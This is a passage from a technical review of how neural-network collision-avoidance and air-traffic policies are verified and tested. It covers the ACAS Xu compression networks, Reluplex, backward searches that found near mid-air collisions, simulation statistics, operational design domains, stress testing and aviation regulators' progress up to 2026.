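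Even a thinned-out version of this table takes up more than 2 GB, while older certified avionics can comfortably hold about 120 MB. So Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72% to 74% of the time, because a small error in the scores can change which advisory ranks first. Penalising such errors more heavily raised the figure to between 90% and 94%. The network was 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation.

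In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the final networks had 1.45 NMACs per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.47. The networks alerted slightly less often but reversed the direction of a turn more often (3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table). By these averages, compressing the table into networks caused almost no loss in performance.

These networks are research prototypes, not the operational system. RTCA published the standard for that system, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)*, in December 2020. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe the ACAS X logic as a numeric table and mention neural compression only as recent research.

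### One output or a whole encounter

An open-loop check tests whether a single run of a network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for doing this and applied it to an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check, but there are $2^{300}$ combinations of states. Reluplex puts off most of these choices. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, lets units temporarily hold inconsistent values, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. If the search rules out every case, no such input exists, apart from possible rounding errors.

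The researchers used Reluplex to check ten rules. Among those that held, the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a set of situations with the intruder directly ahead, and one network always advised a strong right turn when an intruder was near and approaching from the left. Another rule failed. It required the network to either continue a previous "weak left" advisory or output "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large, but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

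They also tested whether small input changes could alter the advisory at five arbitrary points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any scaled input altered the advisory. At the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough but one of 0.025 was not. Proving that no harmful change exists requires a method like this, because a gradient-based attack can only find such changes.

None of these results shows that the aircraft stay apart. Even if a network always advises a turn when an intruder is ahead, the turn may be too slow or a later advisory may undo it. A closed-loop check therefore includes the aircraft's motion and follows the advisories until the encounter ends.

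In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) checked whether two simplified systems of their own, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, could allow a near midair collision (NMAC). They divided all possible situations into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could issue in each cell. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, they calculated every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set contains no NMAC, the system is safe under the assumed aircraft motion. The method deliberately overestimates what is reachable, so a failed proof doesn't show that a collision can happen.

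Both systems passed verification when aircraft motion was tightly limited. For HorizontalCAS, the analysis covered 74 million cells, took 227 hours of processor time and guaranteed a separation of at least 1,046 feet. But it assumed that the ownship always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and the proof failed in initial tests with equal speeds. It also failed with position errors of up to 5% of the distance, because in many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn and might keep alternating between them. VerticalCAS failed for a similar reason with a three-second pilot delay, until the researchers blocked repeated reversals.

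### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove closed-loop safety for the 45 prototype networks over their whole operating range. That range covers distances up to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second (59 to 711 knots) and intruder speeds from zero to 1,200 feet per second.

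They made every assumption easy for the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. "Clear of conflict" means flying straight. An NMAC is a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation, checked once a second. The search works as follows:

1. Divide all NMAC states into boxes. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 boxes.
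2. Take one box and run the aircraft's motion backwards for one second. The last advisory fixes the turn rate, so this calculation is exact.
3. Round the resulting states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the states in which a network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that are left. If none remain, the box is safe. If one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path from normal flight to an NMAC.

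Rounding the inputs (quantisation) leaves a finite number of cases to check, and the method only has to run the networks, not analyse their internal structure. Rounding also changes the system slightly, so Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, they halved the grid steps and searched again. They prove that this process ends either with a safe rounded system or with an NMAC in the original one. A safety proof applies only to the rounded system.

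### Four collisions

The first search found NMACs in the original networks, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail. The table compares the distances between the aircraft under the networks' advice with the distances if neither aircraft turns, calculated from the published starting positions. In the third case the aircraft start at different heights, so the distances are for the moment when vertical separation is lost.

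| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance if both fly straight | Distance with the networks' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast intruder from the left | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | about 490 ft | 309 ft |
| Fast intruder from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | about 4,260 ft | 254 ft |
| Both fast, at different heights | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | about 56,000 ft | 499 ft |
| Slower intruder from the right | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | under 100 ft | under 500 ft |

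In the second and third encounters, the networks caused the NMAC. The second begins with the intruder 61,462 feet away, behind the ownship and to its left. The ownship flies at 68 knots and the intruder at 652. The intruder's path will cross behind the ownship, which is already moving clear. After seven seconds, a network advises a weak right turn, towards that path. The ownship keeps turning right, more sharply near the end, until it has turned 88 degrees. Sixty-one seconds after the start, the two aircraft are 254 feet apart.

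In the first encounter the aircraft are already on course for an NMAC, and the networks issue a right-turn advisory as soon as the intruder is in range. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, so the turn could begin earlier, or an extra "do not turn" advisory. The second idea suits this encounter's geometry better, because a weak right turn lasting 18 seconds, followed by straight flight, would have left about 1,200 feet between the aircraft. Instead, the networks kept the ownship turning through 102 degrees, which brought it back towards the intruder.

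The fourth encounter points to a flaw in the inputs. The networks receive the intruder's bearing as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so this input jumps from one end of its range to the other when an intruder passes directly behind the ownship. When this happens in the fourth encounter, a few seconds before the NMAC, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. Aziz and Wei's policy for air taxis avoids the jump by using the sine and cosine of the bearing.

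Most of the unsafe cases had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved that the rounded system was safe in this range, which took 3.7 million checks and 32 minutes. The system was unsafe at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the third encounter comes from that range.

### Why the average results looked good

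These encounters are rare. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, spread evenly over the operating range. On average, each batch contained 17 NMACs, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights, the rate was about one in 21 million. In all 150 million simulations at equal height, the fastest ownship in an NMAC flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

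The earlier tests drew their encounters from models of real air traffic, in which a 652-knot aircraft behind a 68-knot one at the same height is probably even rarer. In such a test, a network can prevent thousands of NMACs and cause a few others that don't visibly affect the average. The earlier tests also used slightly different networks, with 45 units per layer instead of the 50 in Bak and Tran's.

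The counterexamples prove that the networks can fail, but they don't show how often this would happen in service. They also don't show that compression is to blame, despite the paper's title, because Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the original table. Comparing the networks with the table would give something like a shortfall, with the table treated as the better-trained policy. Some of the harmful turns may come from the table itself. Its designers optimised it for intruders that accelerate at random, and a turn that is sensible against an intruder that might swerve can be wrong against one that never does.

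More varied training, the usual remedy in the earlier cases, would not obviously help here because the training data already covered these speeds, distances and angles. The networks may instead need to copy the table more accurately, but that would help only if the table gives the right advice.

### What verification can handle now

The prototype networks are still a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the original ten rules, which make 186 open-loop problems across the 45 networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that a random input breaks a rule, also for a single output.

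In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) check a network against its table at every grid point. They store each wrong answer in a small correction table, which the system consults before the network. For HorizontalCAS, the network and corrections together are almost a thousand times smaller than the full table. This combination is certain to match the full table at every grid point, but not between them. Matching the table prevents collisions only if the table's advice does.

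All these methods depend on small networks or few inputs, and learned resolvers for many aircraft have neither. Bak and Tran's rounded state consists of five numbers, and each further intruder adds four (two for position, one for heading and one for speed). With 100 possible values for each number, one intruder gives 10 billion combinations, two give $10^{18}$ and five give $10^{42}$. A backward search visits only some of these combinations, but no computer could visit more than a negligible fraction of $10^{42}$.

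Bak and Tran's intruder flies straight, so one step backwards involves five possible advisories. The number grows when the other aircraft also react. If ten aircraft all followed the networks, there would be $5^{10}$ combinations of advisories, or almost 10 million. Networks with memory are even harder to check, because their past observations become part of the state.

Many learned resolvers also choose actions at random, so a worst-case proof must cover a drone that happens to speed up at every step. Always taking the most probable action would avoid this, but it would also remove the randomness that may have helped Guo and colleagues' aircraft. The alternative is to bound the probability of an NMAC over a whole encounter, which is much harder than bounding the probability of one wrong output.

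ACAS X keeps the problem smaller by scoring each intruder separately and combining the scores with the same worst-case rule as Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer's table-based system. This also works with the compressed networks. In one simulation by Julian and colleagues, it kept ten aircraft at least 5,564 feet apart. Open-loop checks remain practical because each network receives data on one intruder at a time. But a closed-loop proof for one intruder assumes that the ownship follows the advisory for that intruder, and a second intruder can make the system choose a different one.

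Julian and Kochenderfer suggest a partial solution to this: calculating how long the ownship can safely ignore an intruder. In one HorizontalCAS test, they could still guarantee safety if the ownship began responding while it had at least 24 seconds of straight flight left before the intruder could come within 2,000 feet, but not if it had only 20 seconds. An ownship could use this margin to deal with one intruder before responding to the next, provided the second encounter leaves it enough time.

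## What simulator results can show about operational safety

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 simulated episodes without an NMAC. Several policies in the earlier cases had shorter tests than that, but even 1,000 clean episodes do not show that the NMAC rate is zero. If each episode has a probability $p$ of an NMAC, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

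$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 episodes, the bound is 0.003 per episode. If 30 aircraft fly for ten minutes each, an episode contains 5 flight hours, so the true rate could be as high as 6 NMACs in 10,000 flight hours.

ICAO's target level of safety for en-route airspace is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of separation in each dimension (along the route, to the side and vertically). Most near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are not accidents. If one in 20 were fatal, ICAO's target would allow about one NMAC per 10 million flight hours. The 1,000 episodes without an NMAC do not rule out a rate 6,000 times as high.

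Showing an NMAC rate below 1 in 10 million flight hours with the same confidence takes 30 million flight hours without an NMAC, or 6 million episodes. If one NMAC occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. Running this many episodes is feasible. Brittain and Wei's training run completed 20,000 episodes in a little under four days, and at that speed 100 computers would finish 6 million in about 12 days.

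### Conditions the simulator leaves out

The calculation assumes that the simulated episodes are a fair sample of real flying. If the simulator omits a condition that occurs for a share $q$ of flight time, the real NMAC rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_{in} + q\,r_{out}$$

where $r_{in}$ is the rate in the simulated conditions and $r_{out}$ the rate in the omitted one. More simulated hours make $r_{in}$ more certain but provide no information about $r_{out}$. Suppose GPS interference affects one flight hour in 1,000, and the policy then has an NMAC every 10 hours. The second term alone is 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the target, and it would stay there after a billion hours of simulation with perfect GPS.

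Adding interference to the simulator helps only if it resembles real interference. Zongo and colleagues simulated errors that came and went from one second to the next, whereas real interference usually persists.

Checking a simulator is therefore part of the safety evidence, and the value of the check depends on what the simulator is compared with. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports a check of the digital twin used in Project Bluebird, a research programme that NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, runs with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The digital twin is a simulator built to reproduce real airspace. When it replayed the instructions from 46 trainee exercises, aircraft ended up on average 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles from their original tracks, well within the 2.5 miles that instructors considered unlikely to change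 which aircraft came into conflict. But the original tracks came from the training college's simulator, so this check shows only that one simulator reproduces another.

Pepper and colleagues go further for the same digital twin by setting out an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the simulator's accuracy to measured evidence. Such a case covers particular uses. For example, accurate simulation of airliner descents is good evidence that the simulator is suitable for testing a policy that controls airliners, but hardly any evidence that it is suitable for testing one that steers drones through gusts between buildings.

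### Errors that never became losses of separation

Waiting for NMACs is a slow way to evaluate a policy. Assessors can find problems sooner by judging how a controller handles traffic, as they did in the Bluebird trials. In August 2025, the rule-based controller handled three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not had access to, and no aircraft lost separation. By the calculation above, 90 minutes without a loss of separation is compatible with a rate of up to two an hour, so this result is almost no evidence of safety. In the same 90 minutes, however, the assessors noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation, and they graded safety unsatisfactory.

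Ensuring separation means keeping aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow, and Carvell and colleagues also required this of their policies. A simulator could check any learned policy for this automatically. At regular intervals, it would run a copy of the traffic forwards, much as the Mallard planner does, and count the pairs of aircraft that lose separation.

Such counts accumulate much faster than NMACs, but nobody has established how many of these failures lead to an NMAC. It is therefore easier to use the counts to rank policies than to show that a target has been met. Human marking is also only moderately consistent. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 exercises, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their scores were as consistent for machines as for trainees.

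### Stating where a policy may be used

One way to handle a policy that is safe only in certain conditions is to permit its use only in those conditions. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), expects evidence that an AI-based system works safely within a declared operational domain, and suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for. EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes this domain, which applies to the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which applies to the component that contains the trained model. The two can differ if, for example, a tracking filter lets the system accept position reports that are five seconds late, but its policy was trained only on reports that arrived without delay.

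A learned drone resolver from NASA shows what an operational design domain (ODD) might look like. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to change one drone's heading to avoid another.

| Condition | In training | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Two drones at the same height | A third drone |
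| Speed | Both cruise at 20 m/s | A faster or slower intruder |
| Angle between headings | 20 to 160 degrees | Nearly head-on, or overtaking |
| Warning time | 200 seconds from the crossing | An intruder detected late |

The third row excludes encounters within 20 degrees of head-on, which would make up about 17% of encounters between drones flying in random directions at equal speeds. This share is larger than the range of angles suggests because drones meet more often when they are closing quickly. The 100 validation encounters came from the same generator as the 150 training encounters, so they include no encounters this close to head-on. An operator could limit the policy to routes that never meet at these angles, or the researchers could train and test it on such encounters.

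A list of ranges can also overstate what training covered. If training included dense traffic only in calm air and light traffic only in strong wind, both ranges are covered, but dense traffic in strong wind is not. The evidence for an ODD therefore has to include combinations of conditions. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for the network inside it.

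### Detecting a departure in flight

Conditions change during a flight, so the system also needs to detect when it has left its ODD. Checking each input against its permitted range is simple but misses unfamiliar combinations. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation $\mathbf{x}$ is from the training average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

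The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each input varied in training and which inputs varied together. Suppose dense traffic was usually slow in training, with a correlation of −0.9 between the number of aircraft and their average speed. Traffic that is two standard deviations denser and two standard deviations slower than average has a distance of 2.1, which is unremarkable. If the same dense traffic is instead two standard deviations faster than average, the distance is 8.9, even though its speed is no further from the average.

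A second kind of detector predicts where every aircraft will be a few seconds later and raises an alarm if the predictions keep failing, as they would in an unexpected wind or when a pilot ignores an instruction. A third could use disagreement between repeated runs of the network, which Guo and colleagues used for voting. None of these can detect an aircraft that has never appeared in the data, and they can also miss a false GPS position that changes smoothly.

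A hypothetical example illustrates how much a good detector achieves. A fleet leaves its operational design domain (ODD) once every 100 flight hours. Without intervention, one departure in 50 ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The detector misses 5% of departures. When it catches one, a fallback takes over, which fails once in 1,000 times.

| Source of NMACs | Calculation | Flight hours per NMAC |
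|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.01 × 0.02 | 5,000 |
| Departures the detector misses | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 100,000 |
| Departures it catches, but the fallback fails | 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.001 | 105,000 |
| With detector and fallback, in total | | 51,000 |

The detector cuts the fleet's NMAC rate by a factor of ten, but the rate is still almost 200 times the target. A perfect detector would only double the interval between NMACs, because the fallback's failures would remain. With this equipment, the fleet would meet the target only if it left its ODD no more than about once every 19,500 hours. Most of the safety therefore has to come from training the policy for the conditions it will face in operation.

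The 5% figure needs its own evidence. To show a miss rate below 5% by the same rule of three, a tester has to create 60 departures and the detector has to catch all of them. The result applies only to departures like those tested. If the detector tends to miss the most dangerous kind, the second row of the table is too optimistic.

A detector that runs every second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs will do so every 2.8 flight hours, or 36 times for each real departure in this fleet. That rate is acceptable if the alarms trigger an automatic fallback that flies well, but a person who receives them will probably stop taking them seriously.

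### Whether the handover leaves enough time

In the 600-metre encounter from the earlier sections, a drone has 30 seconds to gain 10 metres of clearance. If the detector needs five seconds of data, an onboard geometric rule that takes over in one second leaves 24 seconds, so the drone must move sideways at about 0.4 m/s. A remote pilot who needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and respond leaves only five seconds, so the drone must move at 2 m/s. If detection takes ten seconds instead of five, the pilot has no time left to move the drone.

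Airliners need much longer. At 450 knots, an aircraft that turns 22.5 degrees takes 105 seconds to move 5 miles off its original track. If a controller needs 30 seconds to take over and the crew another 15 to respond, the alarm has to come at least two and a half minutes before the closest point of approach. By then, a policy that has left its ODD may have put several pairs of aircraft on converging paths, and the controller has to deal with all of them. A policy that ensured separation in the assessors' sense would make the handover much easier, because aircraft would stay apart while the controller worked out what to do.

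In NASA's plans for drone traffic, tactical separation begins three minutes before a predicted near mid-air collision. Yarramreddy and colleagues' policy handles this stage. A separate detect-and-avoid system handles conflicts that remain in the last minute, with collision avoidance as a backup. The policy's training reward therefore includes a large penalty for any conflict still unresolved when one minute remains. One layer can make up for another's failure only if they fail for different reasons, and bad GPS data could cause errors in all of them.

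The fallback can also be less safe than the learned policy. In Groot and colleagues' layered airspace, the shortest-way-out rule did worse than the policy at the highest traffic density tested, so a system that switched to the rule because traffic had become too dense could reduce safety. The fallback needs its own tests, in the conditions that trigger the handover and starting from the situations the policy has led to.

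Restricting what the fallback can do makes those tests more manageable. *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Breeden, 2023) describes a simulator for air-taxi emergencies built around this idea, which engineers call run-time assurance. A learned policy can choose only from a short list of well-tested manoeuvres: small heading changes, returning to the planned route, or landing immediately. The published experiments establish a baseline with no learned policy and no wind, so they do not yet show how well a learned policy would choose.

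### Searching for failures

Random simulation is inefficient for finding rare failures. In Bak and Tran's random tests of the ACAS Xu networks, aircraft at the same altitude had a near mid-air collision about once in 88,000 encounters. A test of 1,000 such encounters would have missed the problem 99% of the time.

Adaptive stress testing turns the search itself into a learning problem. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it in the 2010s to test prototypes of ACAS X. A second algorithm controls everything the policy does not, such as wind, sensor errors, pilot delays and the intruder's manoeuvres. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that ends in an NMAC:

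$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to an NMAC occurring}$$

The algorithm also receives a higher reward when the aircraft come closer together, which guides its search before it finds its first failure. It only has to run the simulator, so it works on networks far too large for formal verification.

Unlike an adversarial attack, which may choose any change within its bound, this method accounts for how probable each change is. Suppose that two sequences of five position errors both cause an NMAC. The first has one error of four standard deviations and four errors of zero. The second has five errors of 1.5 standard deviations, all in the same direction. For independent Gaussian errors, the log-probabilities differ only in the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum z^2$, which is −8 for the first sequence and −5.6 for the second. The second sequence is about 11 times as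 likely, so a designer should fix that weakness first.

But these probabilities come from the tester's model. If a building reflects GPS signals, the five errors are not independent, and the second sequence is far more likely than calculated. Stress testing also cannot find a failure that requires a disturbance missing from the simulator, and a search that finds no failures does not prove safety. A list of failures does not show how often they would occur. To estimate that, the tester has to record how much more often each sequence occurred in the search than it would in real flight, and reduce its weight by that factor.

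### A test plan for unfamiliar conditions

When a search finds failures, the remedy depends on their cause. If the conditions were unfamiliar to the agent, more varied training can help. If the conditions are hard for any policy, the operator needs wider spacing, better sensors or a narrower operational design domain. The test plan needs a reference policy for each new condition, because how far the agent falls short of that policy shows which cause applies.

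A thorough plan would test each disturbance alone and then in combination. The invented figures below are NMACs per 1,000 flights.

| Test conditions | Original policy | Policy trained for them | Performance drop | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Late reports | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wind and late reports | 14 | 7 | 12 | 7 |

A designer would expect from the separate tests that the two disturbances together would cause a drop of 4 and a shortfall of 1. In the combined test, the drop is 12 and the shortfall is 7, so training on the combination could avoid over half of the damage. Pham and colleagues' results for extra traffic and uncertain manoeuvres suggest that interactions like this do occur.

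Six kinds of disturbance give 23 test conditions: each disturbance alone (6), each pair (15), all six together, and none. Training five copies of a policy for each condition means 115 training runs. If each run took four days, that would be 460 days of computing, which is easy to divide among many machines. The number of test flights also matters, because a difference between 14 and 7 NMACs in 1,000 flights could well be chance, while a difference between 140 and 70 in 10,000 flights could not. Testing every policy with the same traffic and the same random disturbances makes the comparison more precise.

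At least one disturbance should be kept out of all training, and the designers should not know which one. NATS does this in its final exercises, for both human trainees and machines. If a policy has been trained on every disturbance in the plan, its results show only that it can handle those disturbances.

### Advice to a controller

Some of these demands may seem excessive for a tool that only advises. If a controller reviews every suggestion and remains responsible for separation, a bad one need not cause harm, and the controller can fall back on the system already in use. On this view, good simulator results and a competent controller are enough. EASA's principle of proportionality partly supports this view, since tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. It would also fit NATS's *Project Bluebird*, which describes its AI agents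 as potential advisers to controllers.

Keeping the controller's verification independent is difficult. Suppose a tool gives 200 suggestions per shift and one in 10,000 is unsafe, so a controller sees an unsafe one about every 50 shifts. A controller who catches 99% of these lets through one unsafe suggestion per million. If months of good advice lower the catch rate to 80%, one in 50,000 gets through, 20 times as many. Because brittle policies fail in unusual conditions, unsafe suggestions are also likely to come when the controller is busiest. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

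The reply still allows for advisory tools, but it changes the evidence they need. Simulating the policy alone measures how often its advice is bad, but not how often people accept that bad advice. Measuring acceptance requires trials that give working controllers some deliberately wrong advice and last long enough for habits to form. Relying on simulation is much easier to justify when the advice concerns schedules hours ahead, because controllers then separate the aircraft without the tool.

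### What aviation bodies had tested by late 2026

The most widely used AI system is of this last kind. The FAA began using the planning tool SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that all 22 of its en-route centres would get it, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. SMART predicts congestion from about 200 data streams and recommends changes to schedules and routes, which local managers can reject. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for separation. The president of their union likewise said that "Humans will separate airplanes," as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

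More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA in October to suspend SMART until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation and training. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. SMART expanded nationally 50 days after its launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing.

NASA's learned resolver was at a much earlier stage. Yarramreddy and colleagues call their March 2025 results preliminary and say that training had not converged. Germany's national aerospace centre, DLR, simulated human and digital controllers working together and found that they could divide tasks efficiently (*KI-Einsatz könnte Flugsicherung effizienter machen*, 2026). Boeing flew a learned policy on a Cessna in 2021, but no aviation authority or air navigation provider appears to have published a trial in which such a policy separated real traffic.

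EASA was still writing its rules for AI in 2026. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and in June 2026 it released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

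NATS had come closest to testing automated controllers under operational standards, but the two it put through the exams for trainee controllers were not learned policies. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air navigation providers' trade body, NATS researcher Richard Cannon explains that one of them struggled because it had to plan less far ahead to keep up with the exam in real time. A simulator that pauses while the software computes would have hidden this problem. Cannon's team was still adding weather to the simulations at the time of the interview.

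The next step was to be a shadow trial in 2026, which Karp and Iannotta describe in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An AI agent would receive live data from the London control centre and direct digital copies of the aircraft, while human controllers directed the real ones. This would expose the agent to real traffic, weather and gaps in the data without risk to anyone. But the real aircraft would follow the human controllers' instructions, so once the agent chose differently, the outcome of its choice would again have to be simulated. NATS does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.
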